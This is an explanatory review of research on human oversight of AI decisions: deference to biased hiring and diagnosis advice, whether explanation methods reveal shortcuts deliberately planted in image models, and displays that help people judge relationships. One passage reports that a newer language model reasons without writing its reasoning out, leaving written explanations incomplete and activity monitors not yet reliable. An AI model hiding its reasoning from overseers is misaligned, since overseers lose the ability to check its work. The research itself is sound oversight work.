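Wilson, Sim and colleagues at the University of Washington tested how people respond to socially charged AI advice in *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025). In their experiment, 528 people in the United States screened applicants for 16 occupations. In each scenario, they had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three people to interview. Two candidates were white men and two were men from one other group (Black, Asian or Hispanic). All four had résumés of similar quality, on which names and student and cultural organisations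 indicated race. The fifth candidate was clearly unqualified, and the researchers discarded any scenario in which a participant chose him.

Participants therefore had to choose two candidates from one racial group and one from the other. The researchers measured how often two of the three chosen candidates were white. Each participant first worked through a scenario without AI, then three with simulated AI recommendations: one neutral, one with a moderate racial bias and one with an extreme bias. The researchers based the moderate bias on how often real language models had favored white candidates in their tests, and reversed its direction for some participants.

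| Recommendations | High-status jobs: AI favours white candidates | High-status jobs: participants do | Low-status jobs: AI favours white candidates | Low-status jobs: participants do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49.3% | – | 41.4% |
| Neutral | 50% | 48.8% | 50% | 53.7% |
| Moderate bias for white candidates | 73.7% | 75.0% | 76.5% | 70.4% |
| Extreme bias for white candidates | 100% | 90.4% | 100% | 84.8% |
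| Moderate bias against white candidates | 26.3% | 25.0% | 23.5% | 22.7% |
| Extreme bias against white candidates | 0% | 9.3% | 0% | 13.8% |

The neutral recommendations are the best comparison, because participants always completed the scenario without AI first, before they had any practice. For high-status jobs, extreme bias moved the share of white majorities by about 40 percentage points in either direction from the neutral condition. Some of the smaller shifts under moderate bias were not statistically significant.

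Participants' existing biases explain little of this. They had no clear racial preference when they worked alone, and their choices followed the recommendations whichever group the recommendations favoured. Scores on a test of unconscious associations between race and status didn't help predict their choices, and neither did their stated beliefs about the competence of racial groups. Taking the association test before the hiring task seemed to lead participants to select candidates who went against the stereotype about 13% more often, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant.

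The experiment can't distinguish participants who missed the bias from those who noticed it and deferred, because the researchers asked about the quality and importance of the recommendations, not their racial pattern. Participants also had little chance to notice a pattern, partly because they saw too few cases. A system that picked two of the four qualified candidates at random would pick two from the same racial group a third of the time, so even the extreme recommendations could look like chance in a single scenario. For low-status jobs, the moderate and extreme recommendations each participant saw were generally biased in opposite directions.

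Following the advice was also reasonable in each individual case, because the candidates were about equally qualified and someone who used the recommendation to break a tie did not end up with a worse candidate. The harm appears only across many decisions, when ties are repeatedly broken against the same group.

Participants' opinions of the recommendations did not reliably show how much the advice had influenced them. Among those who called the recommendations poor, extreme bias against white candidates still lowered the probability of a white majority for high-status jobs by 44.6 points compared with no AI. Among those who said the recommendations weren't important, extreme bias changed choices by an average of 49.3 points when it went against stereotypes and 4 points when it matched them. Reviewers could therefore be sincere but wrong when they tell an employer whether they rely on a hiring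 tool.

### Professionals who knew that the advice could discriminate

In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024), Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 professionals in Italy and Germany with relevant experience in human resources or banking, and told them about the bias. Of these, 460 decided alone, 474 had advice from a "fair" AI system and 477 had advice from a "generic" one.

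The applicants were real people who had earlier spent five minutes adding up sets of four numbers, and had also received a loan and decided how much to repay. The researchers trained the AI systems to predict performance on these two tasks. The generic system used gender, nationality, age, education, income and an interview score, and it strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The fair system didn't use gender or nationality.

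Each professional chose between two applicants 12 times. Those in human resources earned more if the person they hired added up more numbers, and those in banking earned more if the borrower repaid more. The researchers told users of the generic system that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. They also showed these users which characteristics the system favoured, how strongly it favoured them, and its grades for both applicants in each pair.

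The professionals didn't follow the advice closely. Even when the system rated one applicant much higher, they chose that person only about 55% of the time. They followed the generic system as much as the fair one. Yet the advice changed the overall outcome:

- Without AI, the professionals favoured women and Germans.
- With the fair system, their preference for women disappeared, but the bias by nationality remained.
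- With the generic system, they discriminated against women and Italians.

Participants who read the instructions knew about the bias, so a failure to notice it probably doesn't explain the result. A bias shared by participants doesn't explain the result for gender either, because the group without AI had favoured women. The generic system's users must have deferred to it to some extent. They had a financial reason to do so, since both systems predicted performance well enough that most participants would have earned more by always following the advice.

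The results for nationality are less clear because German and Italian participants, who stated their preferences before choosing, tended to prefer applicants of their own nationality. A German who chose a German applicant on the generic system's advice may have deferred to it or simply agreed with it. Across all the groups, people's stated preferences affected their choices to the same degree with either system as without one, so having an AI system to consult didn't make people act more or less on their prejudices.

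Gaudeul and colleagues describe the low rate of agreement as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice. This reluctance is compatible with the effect on women, because even a weak influence matters if it is always in the same direction. Most of these professionals could truthfully have said that they often overruled the system. A rater can't detect a 55% preference in 50 comparisons, and each of these professionals had only 12 decisions in which to notice the system's influence.

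The researchers also interviewed 13 of the participants, who saw themselves as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. When the company's interests conflicted with their own view of fairness, they put the company first. Better detection of bias would not remove this deference.

### Advice that made a rare disease seem common

The hiring experiments compared how systems treated different groups. A system can also be biased about how common something is, and people are prone to similar errors. When judging how likely something is in a particular case, they tend to give too little weight to how common it is overall, which is called base rate neglect. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) tested how this tendency combines with a system trained on too many cases of one disease.

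In the experiment, 46 people in the United Kingdom diagnosed patients with a common cold, influenza or dengue fever from a list of ten symptoms that all three diseases can cause. The instructions described colds as the most prevalent human disease, influenza as common and dengue as very rare, with only six locally acquired cases reported in Europe. For each patient, participants gave a diagnosis, saw the AI system's advice and could then change their answer.

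Every participant judged 60 patients with each of two systems. The researchers had trained one on equal numbers of dengue, cold and influenza cases. For the other, they kept only 5% of the cold and influenza cases, so it diagnosed dengue too often. They chose the patients so that each system was right about 30 and wrong about 30, so the systems made the same number of errors but of different kinds.

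Before seeing any advice, participants chose influenza about as often as a cold, and dengue about 63 times for every 100 times they chose a cold. Because participants chose dengue less often, the researchers take this to mean that they mostly took its base rate into account. But someone who took "six cases in Europe" seriously would hardly ever have chosen dengue.

The balanced system's advice lowered the odds of choosing dengue over a cold to 0.79 times their earlier level. This factor was twice as large for the unbalanced system, so its advice raised the odds to about 1.58 times their earlier level (0.79 × 2.00). Participants also gave an initial diagnosis before seeing the advice for each patient. The odds that this diagnosis was dengue fell as they worked with the balanced system and rose as they worked with the unbalanced one.

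Participants seemed to distrust the unbalanced system. When their first answer was wrong and its advice was right, they switched to the right answer only 12% of the time, compared with 55% with the balanced system. When their first answer was right and the advice was wrong, they kept their answer 75% of the time, compared with 58% with the balanced system. They resisted the unbalanced system's advice in most cases, but still came to diagnose dengue more often. They were also worse at telling its good advice from bad, since they switched from a right answer to a wrong one at a higher rate (25%) than from a wrong answer to a right one (12%).

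The drift in the initial answers resembles the lasting errors that Vicente and Matute found, and simple deference can't explain it. Whether the drift was a mistake is less certain. The mix of diseases in the experiment did not match the base rates in the instructions, since the balanced set contained the three diseases equally and the unbalanced set contained extra dengue cases. A participant who concluded that dengue was common among these patients may have been right. The researchers also added the analysis of change over time after registering their plan, and the sample was small. An experiment that kept the true frequency of dengue low while the system overdiagnosed it would be a better test.

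### What EU law expects of human overseers

The European Union's AI Act relies on people to catch such problems. As Gaudeul and colleagues note, Article 14 requires human oversight to prevent and minimise risks to fundamental rights, which include protection from discrimination. The article, as adopted in 2024, applies to "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring and credit assessment. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers should be able to understand a system's limits, detect anomalies, remain aware that people tend to rely too much on a system's advice, and disregard or reverse its output in any given case.

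The experiments suggest that an overseer could have all these abilities and still fail to prevent discrimination. Gaudeul and colleagues' participants knew that the generic system could lead them to discriminate, and they were free to overrule it. They often overruled it, but their decisions as a group still shifted against women. Most participants in Vicente and Matute's third experiment detected errors in the advice, but on average they repeated the system's error in more than a third of the cases where its advice was wrong.

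Being able to reverse a decision helps most when an overseer can see that the decision is wrong. In Wilson and colleagues' experiment, no single recommendation was wrong, so an overseer could approve each one without seeing anything unusual. To detect the bias, someone would have to compare selection rates across many decisions, and often across many overseers.

None of these experiments tested an organisation that was following Article 14. Participants had no running totals by group and no long experience with the system, both of which a company could provide. The professionals whom Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed asked for guidance on when to overrule the advice and for feedback on how their decisions had turned out. Gaudeul and colleagues recommend that organisations regularly monitor AI-assisted decisions for bias, and suggest also reviewing the cases in which people overruled the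 system. Such a review could detect a preference for women, men or fellow nationals that the overseers had introduced.

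## Whether explanations show people that a model relies on a shortcut

In most of the experiments on biased advice, people saw what a system recommended but not why. Explanation methods try to show what a model used to reach an answer. If they work, an overseer should be able to see a shortcut in the explanation of a single case instead of having to infer it from many pairs of inputs and outputs. Researchers have tested this by building models with known shortcuts and asking people to judge them.

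### Three kinds of explanation

A model for detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays relied on markers that differed between hospitals, as Delzer and Bender (2026) recount in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*. Pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than at others, so the markers predicted it even though they contained no information about the lungs.

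Suppose another model sorts X-rays of children's hands into age groups, and every training image in the "pre-puberty" group has a hospital's tag in the corner. The model learns to use the tag as a sign of pre-puberty. It will do well on test images from the same source, so people can't tell from its accuracy that it relies on the tag. Three kinds of explanation might show them.

**Feature attribution** methods score each pixel by how much it affected the model's answer and display the scores as a heat map. The simplest version calculates how much a slight change to each pixel would change the answer. If a model relies on a tag in an X-ray, the map should highlight the tag instead of the bones.

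**Scores for named concepts.** An overseer chooses a concept, such as "wrist" or "hospital tag", and collects images that contain it. The method finds a pattern in the model's internal activity that distinguishes these images from others, then measures how strongly that pattern affects the model's output for an age group. "Hospital tag" should get a high score for pre-puberty, but only if someone thinks to test it.

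Some methods explain a model's output on an image by listing the training images that influenced it most. They estimate how much the model's error on that image would change if a given training image counted for more, and rank the training images by this estimate. If the model relies on a tag that appears in some X-rays, the top of the list for a tagged X-ray should be full of other tagged X-rays. But an overseer who checks an X-ray without a tag may see nothing odd.

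### Testers who saw the maps and stayed unsure

*Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020) describes an early experiment with a model trained on photographs in which every bird appeared against the sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest. When given backgrounds without animals, the model still classified 97% of them by this pattern, labeling sky as "bird" and bamboo as "dog". Most of the explanation methods tested produced heat maps that correctly gave a lot of weight to the background.

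The researchers then asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells models for recognising dog breeds. The testers saw photographs, the model's predictions and heat maps, and rated whether they would recommend the model for sale, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The table shows the median rating for each of three heat-map methods.

| Model | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
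|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Relies on the background | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Trained on wrong labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Most testers of the model with the shortcut noticed that the maps did not highlight the part of the image they expected, but their ratings varied widely, and some still recommended the model. Testers rejected the model trained on wrong labels more firmly, mainly because its predictions were wrong. A model with a shortcut makes good predictions as long as the shortcut holds, so testers who judge by predictions have little reason to reject it. Chen, Jang and Sundar's participants likewise judged a system by its performance and overlooked its training data.

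### How to plant a shortcut and measure it

The background in those photographs was easy to see on a map. In a second set of experiments, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, asked whether explanations also help people who don't know what to look for. They trained models on X-rays of hands, X-rays of knees and photographs of dogs. To plant a shortcut, they added a signal to the training images of one class: a hospital tag, a pattern of vertical stripes or a slight background blur, which is much harder to see.

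A model might not rely on a planted signal, so the researchers tested each model with a "spurious score". They took images that lacked the signal and that the model did not already assign to the linked class, added the signal, and measured the share that the model then assigned to that class. If adding a tag to 200 such X-rays changes 180 answers to "pre-puberty", the score is 0.9. They classed a model as reliant on a signal if its score was above 0.85, and as normal if its scores were below 0.1 for every signal and class.

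The spurious score is a ΔP from a small experiment, the rate of "pre-puberty" answers with the tag minus the rate without it. The researchers chose images for which the rate without the tag is zero, so the score equals the rate with the tag. Only the tag changes in the images, so a confounder can't explain the result.

The researchers then compared explanations from reliant and normal models in three ways:

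- **Known signal:** Does the reliant model's explanation of an image with the signal match an ideal one that marks only the signal? A close match is good.
- **Unknown signal:** On images without the signal, do the reliant model's explanations look like the normal model's? If so, nothing would alert an overseer who has only such images.
- **False alarm:** On images with the signal, do the normal model's explanations look like the reliant model's? If so, an overseer may blame a model that ignores the signal.

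They compared heat maps using a standard measure of how similar two images look. They treated values of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. The table gives the results for hand X-rays, with three of the four mapping methods (gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients) in one column because their scores were similar.

| Measure | Tag: three methods | Tag: guided backpropagation | Blur: three methods | Blur: guided backpropagation |
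|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known signal (high is good) | 0.65–0.67 | 0.81 | 0.19–0.21 | 0.13 |
| Unknown signal (low is good) | 0.35–0.39 | 0.75 | 0.24–0.29 | 0.64 |
| False alarm (low is good) | 0.51–0.55 | 0.68 | 0.47–0.49 | 0.51 |

The maps marked a visible tag fairly well but mostly missed the blur. Guided backpropagation was best at marking the tag, but its maps also differed the least between normal models and models that relied on the shortcut. All four methods tended to highlight the tag even when the model didn't use it.

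Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps would not reveal an unknown tag. The scores of the three similar methods support this less clearly. They range from 0.35 to 0.39, which is only weak similarity on the researchers' own scale, so the two models' maps did differ. But an overseer usually has no normal version of the model to compare it with, and even an odd-looking map can't highlight a tag that isn't in the picture.

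Concept scores revealed the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, but did not reveal the blur. They raised fewer false alarms than maps. When the researchers scored only concepts that a radiologist would think of, such as the wrist, they found no statistically reliable difference between the reliant and normal models.

Lists of training examples revealed a model's reliance on a shortcut only when the image being explained contained the shortcut signal. They could also mislead developers, who may take it as a good sign when the most influential examples belong to the same class as the image. Such matches were more common in models that relied on the shortcut, so the shortcut made those models look sounder.

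### What 200 people made of the explanations

The same researchers asked 200 people to rate models for recognising dog breeds. About half had trained a machine-learning model before. Some participants, chosen at random, got an explicit warning about possible spurious signals. Participants saw the predictions either alone or with one kind of explanation, and rated from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend the model for use. The table shows the medians.

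| What people saw | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Reliant model, no warning | Reliant model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Heat maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, people gave the model that relied on the shortcut a median rating of 3 with every kind of explanation. Since they didn't clearly reject it, Adebayo and colleagues judge that none of the methods was effective. That may be slightly too harsh, because people who saw only predictions gave the same model a 4, and the paper marks the differences as statistically significant. With maps or concept scores, people still gave the normal model a 4, so these explanations seem to have made people slightly more doubtful of the right model. Influential examples also lowered the normal model's rating,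 which suggests that they made people more doubtful in general.

Among people warned about a possible shortcut, only those who saw concept scores rejected the model that relied on one. Adebayo and colleagues limit this success to visible signals. The warning did not help people who saw only predictions. People needed both a reason to suspect a shortcut and a method that could test for it.

### A bias hidden behind a college

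Anyone who notices a hospital tag can easily tell that it is irrelevant to a child's age. Other features, called proxies, look relevant but stand in for something the model should ignore. Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, tested whether explanations reveal bias that works through a proxy.

The researchers had 350 people in the United States predict whether applicants for small loans would repay on time. The applicants came from a real lending website, but the researchers gave each an invented gender, linked to repayment so that a model would learn to favour men. The profiles and the model included gender for some participants and, for the others, the applicant's college, which was sometimes a women's college.

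Participants judged ten applicants with the model's predictions. Some also saw a bar chart showing how much each feature counted for or against the applicant. The researchers then told everyone that the model's predictions were unfair to women. Some of the participants who saw applicants' colleges also got a chart showing which colleges were associated with women, while the rest of that group learned only that models can discriminate through proxies. Everyone then judged ten more applicants.

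The researchers measured fairness by asking participants whether the model was fair across genders and by calculating parity, the rate at which participants accepted women divided by the rate at which they accepted men. The model's own parity was 0.67, because it accepted two of the five women and three of the five men in each set of ten.

| Change tested | Model uses gender | Model uses college |
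|---|---|---|
| Adding explanations | More people saw unfairness; parity fell | No clear change in perceived fairness; parity fell |
| Disclosing the bias, without explanations | No clear change | No clear change |
| Disclosing the bias and the link between college and gender, without explanations | – | More people saw unfairness; no clear change in parity |
| Disclosing the bias, with explanations | No clear change in perceived fairness or parity | People rated the model less fair; parity rose |
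| Disclosing the bias and the link, with explanations | – | More people saw unfairness; parity rose |

A difference of one approval between five women and five men could easily be chance, so participants couldn't have learned of the bias from the predictions. A bar showing that an applicant's gender counted against her reveals the bias directly, but if the bar shows that her college counted against her, the reader must also know that it is a women's college and see why that matters. After learning of the bias, one participant suspected that Bryn Mawr was a women's college but didn't know how to detect discrimination from the charts.

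Explanations also made participants follow the model more closely, whether or not they noticed the bias. Participants who saw explanations accepted fewer women than those who didn't. Some used the bar to come up with their own reasons. One wrote of an applicant from a women's college, "The applicant didn't go to a good college".

Every participant learned of the bias after the first set of applicants and before the second, so the study had no group that could show how much practice alone would have changed judgements. But people without explanations had the same practice, and the parity of their decisions didn't clearly change. The gain was also limited. Participants who had both explanations and disclosures made decisions no fairer than those who had neither, so the disclosures mainly undid the harm that the explanations had caused.

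### Clinicians with a deliberately biased model

People who know a task well might be better at spotting an explanation that makes no sense. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each participant read descriptions of nine patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether they had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. According to the magazine *The Hospitalist*, 226 clinicians saw AI predictions with image-based explanations and 231 saw predictions without explanations.

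Clinicians were 4.4 percentage points more accurate with a standard model and its explanations than without AI. Predictions from a systematically biased model made them 11.3 points less accurate than without AI, and Jabbour and colleagues found that explanations did not reliably reduce this loss.

These clinicians knew medicine, but each saw only six AI predictions, too few to learn where a model tends to go wrong. To notice the bias, they would have had to recognize it from the explanations for individual patients.

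Heat maps may add little even when a model's predictions help. The 2026 review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with AI predictions, and 88.5% with both predictions and heat maps. The last increase, of 0.8 percentage points, could have been due to chance, even though the surgeons always saw the heat maps last and had the most practice by then.

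### Removing suspect concepts from a list

Some models are built to be easier to inspect. A concept bottleneck model first scores an image for concepts people can understand, such as "hooked beak" or "beach", and a simple final step combines the scores into an answer. An overseer can read the full list of concepts the model uses, instead of studying one image at a time, and delete any that shouldn't matter.

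In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models Through Removal and Retraining*, Enouen and Galhotra (2025) had six computer science graduate students mark the concepts that seemed irrelevant to a model's task, which was to distinguish waterbirds from landbirds or cats from dogs. In the training images, the animals tended to appear in typical settings, such as waterbirds on water. One type of model displayed each concept as a set of image patches, and the other displayed it as a short text label.

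The table shows the models' accuracy on the group of images where it was lowest, such as waterbirds on land. This accuracy is low when a model relies on the setting.

| | Patches: birds | Patches: cats and dogs | Text: birds | Text: cats and dogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 71.9% | 52.4% | 25.8% | 84.5% |
| Marked concepts removed | 74.4% | 55.0% | 13.9% | 73.9% |
| Removed, then ordinary retraining | 72.5% | 53.3% | 33.2% | 84.4% |
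| Removed, then corrected retraining | 79.4% | 57.3% | 51.9% | 89.3% |

Deleting the concepts helped the patch models slightly and made the text models worse. The text models used only about 10 to 30 concepts, so they may have had little left to rely on after the deletions. Ordinary retraining used the same skewed images, and the bird model with text labels picked up new background concepts such as "water" and "bamboo".

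The corrected retraining used the students' choices to change the training data. It gave more weight to images that broke the usual pattern, such as a waterbird on land, and mixed pictures of the unwanted concepts into images that followed the pattern. Results varied a lot between runs, especially for the text models, but the average improved in all four cases. The students' judgements were therefore useful, mostly for guiding retraining.

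The students had an easier job than most overseers. Their instructions explained what a shortcut is, gave the example of a model that recognises wolves by the snow, and asked them to look for similar cases. They were therefore forewarned, like some of the participants in Adebayo and colleagues' study. They also had to judge only whether a concept was relevant, not how often it occurred with each answer. Even so, two students who reviewed the same text model agreed on only about half of their choices, compared with 98% for the patch models of birds and 82% for those of cats and dogs.

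Many other correction methods require labels showing which training images contain the unwanted feature. Delzer and Bender compared several such methods and found that those based on explanations generally worked better. But labelling images by hand is often impractical, and an automated labelling tool performed poorly when the features were complex or few images broke the pattern.

### Explanations in words

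Language models can explain themselves in writing, and many write out their reasoning before they answer, but what they write may leave out part of what determined the answer. Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) described this as a growing concern at the AI company Anthropic, whose newer model Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier ones at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

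Lindsey's team therefore also inspects the activity inside its models directly, and has tools that translate it into text. Anthropic already uses such tools to monitor its models, but Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

A description in words could solve one problem that Adebayo and colleagues found with concept scores, because it might mention a feature nobody had thought to test. But an overseer would still need to know how often the tool mentions features the model doesn't use, and how often it omits ones the model does use. Errors may also be harder to notice in a fluent sentence than in a blurry heat map.

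### Why one explanation isn't enough

Even an accurate explanation of one case doesn't establish a relationship across cases. In *ExSum*, Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah (2022) tested how well such explanations generalise, using a model that labels sentences as positive or negative. In one sentence, the word "memorable" scored 0.48 on a scale from −1 to 1, so it pushed the model strongly towards "positive". A reader might conclude that the model generally gives very positive words this much weight.

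The researchers turned this into a testable rule that every word more positive than "memorable" scores at least 0.48. The rule held for only 3.1% of the words it covered. To make it hold for 90%, they had to lower the minimum score to −0.01, at which point it meant little more than that positive words rarely count against a positive answer. In the same sentence as "memorable", the word "for" scored close to zero, but more than a third of such common function words scored above 0.05 or below −0.05.

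When the model labels a tagged X-ray "pre-puberty", the case belongs in cell a of a contingency table, where the tag and the answer occur together. People already tend to overweight this cell, and a heat map that highlights the tag makes the case more striking. The map gives the overseer no information about tagged X-rays that get other answers or about X-rays without tags.

False alarms weaken the evidence further. Suppose that maps highlight the tag for 90% of models that rely on it and 60% of models that don't. A highlighted tag is then only 1.5 times as likely when the model relies on the tag as when it doesn't, so seeing one should hardly change an overseer's mind.

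An overseer may also never see a relevant case. If 2% of X-rays have a tag and the overseer studies the maps for 30 X-rays chosen at random, there is a 55% chance (0.98 to the power 30) that none of those X-rays has a tag.

Explanations are more useful when an overseer counts how often each feature appears in them. *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)*, a 2025 checklist for medical AI, recommends recording how often each feature is among the main contributors to correct and to incorrect predictions. It also suggests combining explanations of the whole model with statistics on how the model treats different groups.

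### Where knowledge of the task helps

*Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* (2024) describes a model that predicted which intensive care patients would die in hospital. A visit from a priest was one of its strong predictors. A statistician with only the data would see a useful predictor, but a clinician can see at once that these visits may happen because staff or relatives expect a death. The clinician can also see that the predictions could go wrong if visiting habits changed.

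The priest's visit appeared by name in a list of features, as "beach" did for the students. The clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' study also had medical knowledge, but they had to apply it to pictures of individual cases. People seem to use their knowledge best when they can read what a model relies on and ask whether it makes sense. They can't do this with features that nobody would name, such as a slight blur, or with proxies whose meaning they don't know.

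Knowledge can also mislead an overseer. One who expects a model to rely on hospital tags may see an illusory correlation, and a map that wrongly highlights a tag would seem to confirm it. But an overseer who suspects the tag can test this directly, without relying on maps, by adding it to a few hundred X-rays and counting how many of the model's answers change.

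## Tables, comparisons and warnings that help people judge

An overseer can add a hospital tag to a few hundred X-rays and count how many of the AI's answers change, rather than rely on an impression. Researchers have tested whether people judge relationships better when they get such counts in a finished table, and whether category names, charts and warnings affect their judgments.

### Single cases against a finished table

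A table should correct the errors people make when they have to remember the cases.

In 1965 William Ward and Herbert Jenkins gave people the same kind of information case by case, in a table, or both ways. *Presentation format influences the strength of causal illusions* (Barreiro, Del Carpio and colleagues, 2025) reports that people with a table were more likely to compare the conditional rates. In Arkes and Harkness's experiments, comparing the rates was the least common strategy when people saw cases one at a time, but the second most common when they saw a table, after comparing the diagonals.

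*Assessment of an Information Integration Account of Contingency Judgment* (Kao and Wasserman, 1993) used only problems in which the two things were unrelated. People who saw the cases one by one judged less accurately than people who saw a table, and weighted the four cells more unevenly.

But a table doesn't remove the error. Barreiro and colleagues asked 256 people how well a substance cured headaches, on a scale from 0 (not at all) to 100 (totally). Eighteen of the 24 patients who took it recovered, as did 6 of the 8 who didn't take it. Both recovery rates are 75%, so the right answer was 0.

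| Display | Average rating |
|---|---|
| One patient at a time | 59 |
| Table of numbers | 54 |
| Table of happy and sad faces | 45 |
| Frequency tree | 40 |

A frequency tree splits patients into those who took the substance and those who didn't, then splits each group by recovery. It shows the group totals, 24 and 8, which people need to work out the rates. In two further studies, people with stronger illusions described simpler reasoning strategies, and trees led more people to use advanced strategies than tables did.

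When participants saw faces or a tree, their ratings fell into two clusters that the averages hide. Some people recognised that the substance did nothing, while others still rated it highly. *Instruction on the Scientific Method Provides (Some) Protection Against Illusions of Causality* notes that a common outcome also inflates people's judgements, even when they have complete summary tables.

### Naming both alternatives

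The row for "no list" is easy to skip because it seems to describe cases where nothing happened. Giving that row its own name might correct this. *Children's and Adults' Interpretation of Covariation Data* (Saffran, Barchfeld and colleagues, 2016) tested the idea in three experiments.

In the first study, 96 second and fourth graders in Munich judged nine tables of plants that had grown or died. About half the children saw rows labeled "fertilizer" and "no fertilizer" and were asked whether the fertilizer was good for plants. The rest saw the same numbers labeled "fertilizer A" and "fertilizer B" and were asked which was better or whether there was no difference. Children who compared two fertilizers were right 76% of the time, compared with 51% for those who judged one, even though having three possible answers instead of two lowered their chance of guessing correctly from 50% to 33%.

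In one table, 24 plants grew and 12 died in each row. Every child who compared fertilizer A with fertilizer B saw that there was no difference, but only 53% of those who compared fertilizer with no fertilizer answered correctly. The children's explanations show why: those with a "no fertilizer" row often mentioned only the plants that had received fertilizer, while those with two named fertilizers almost never looked only at the top row.

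The names helped less when the groups differed in size. In another table, 20 of 30 plants grew in one row and 10 of 15 in the other, so both rates were 67%. Only 37% of children with named fertilizers got this right, compared with 21% of the rest, and the difference could be due to chance. The bulleted-list example also has equal rates in groups of different sizes, 80 and 20.

The second experiment tested whether the question had caused the improvement. Another 24 second graders saw the "no fertilizer" tables with three possible answers: good, not good, or no difference. They were right 50% of the time, compared with 72% for second graders who had compared A with B. The options were still not quite equivalent, because a fertilizer that makes no difference is also "not good for plants".

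The evidence for adults is weaker. In the third experiment, 62 education students judged ten harder tables, and accuracy was about the same with "no fertilizer" (71%) as with two named fertilizers (70%). Saffran and colleagues found an advantage for the names only after dividing each score by the chance of guessing correctly, which is a generous adjustment. If people either know an answer or guess, about 42% would have known it with "no fertilizer" and 55% with two names. The names also had an advantage in the students' explanations, where 73% of those with two named fertilizers compared ratios on most tables, against 47% of the others.

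An overseer could therefore label the rows "bulleted list" and "paragraphs" instead of "list" and "no list". This takes no extra work, but the labels are accurate only if the answers without lists are all paragraphs. If some are tables or blocks of code, each format needs its own row.

### Whether charts do better than text

A chart might help people who find it hard to calculate proportions, because it lets them see the proportions instead. Kale, Wu and Hullman tested this in *Causal Support* (2021), using displays that analysts can make in ordinary software. In their first experiment, 408 people saw how many patients had received a treatment, had a gene known to cause a disease, and got the disease. Participants divided 100 votes between two explanations, that the treatment protects against the disease and that it doesn't.

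The researchers compared the votes with a calculated benchmark. If both explanations are equally likely beforehand, it is:

causal support = ln(probability of the data if the treatment works / probability of the data if it doesn't)

They took the logarithm of the ratio of the votes to put them on the same scale as the benchmark, then measured the slope, which is how much the votes changed as the benchmark changed. The ideal slope is 1. With a slope of 0.5, evidence that favours the treatment by 100 to 1 would move a person only to odds of 10 to 1.

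Each person used one of five displays: a text table, grids of dots, a bar chart, bars they could regroup by clicking, or linked bars they could filter by clicking. The slopes were far below 1 for all five, and no chart was reliably better than the text table. People who had the filterable bars but didn't click barely responded to the evidence, because they had to click to see the comparison they needed.

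People gave too little weight to large samples. If two explanations make exact predictions and 100 cases favour one of them by 3 to 1, then 1,000 cases with the same proportions favour it by about 59,000 to 1 (3 to the tenth power). People who used dots and bars fell further short of the benchmark when samples were large, even though dots and bars show that there are more cases.

In the second experiment, 519 people judged whether the gene caused the disease, stopped the treatment from working, did both or did neither. Kale and colleagues call the combination of both effects confounding. This differs from the earlier example of citations and question difficulty, because the gene didn't influence who got the treatment. Again, no chart reliably beat the text table.

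Many of these participants knew what to compare. Of the 284 who gave a usable description of their method, 79% described a sound way to check whether the gene caused the disease, and 59% a sound way to check whether it blocked the treatment. Only 29% mentioned the number of cases. Their judgements still fell well short of the benchmark, which suggests that an overseer's screen should show the result of the comparison as well as the data. The participants were online workers, and Kale and colleagues note that professional analysts may use charts more deliberately.

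Other experiments have produced conflicting results on bar charts. Cooper and Vallée-Tourangeau found that people tended to judge more accurately with a bar graph than with a contingency table. But Barreiro and colleagues cite an experiment in which existing beliefs influenced people less when they used tables than when they used bar charts.

### A screen for the overseer

For the 100 answers with and without bulleted lists, these results suggest a display like this:

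| Format | Good answers | Share good |
|---|---|---|
| Bulleted list | 60 of 80 | 75% |
| Paragraphs | 15 of 20 | 75% |
| Difference | | 0 points (roughly −22 to +22) |

The 60 good answers with lists now appear next to their total, so they no longer stand out as the largest of four cells. The overseer compares two percentages without having to remember or divide anything. The range in the last row, two standard errors either way, is there because people tend to neglect sample size. With 10,000 answers in the same proportions, it would shrink to about 2 points either way.

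None of the experiments above tested this exact display. They mostly gave people counts, or pictures of counts, and left the calculation to them. Doing the division for people should help those who know which rates to compare but can't work them out, though it may not help someone who misunderstands what the rates mean.

If the overseer suspects a confounder, the screen should show a separate pair of rates for each group. Suppose that the assistant uses lists mostly for hard questions. The same 100 answers could then divide like this:

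| | Bulleted list | Paragraphs | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy questions | 18 of 20 good (90%) | 12 of 15 good (80%) | 10 points |
| Hard questions | 42 of 60 good (70%) | 3 of 5 good (60%) | 10 points |
| All questions | 60 of 80 good (75%) | 15 of 20 good (75%) | 0 points |

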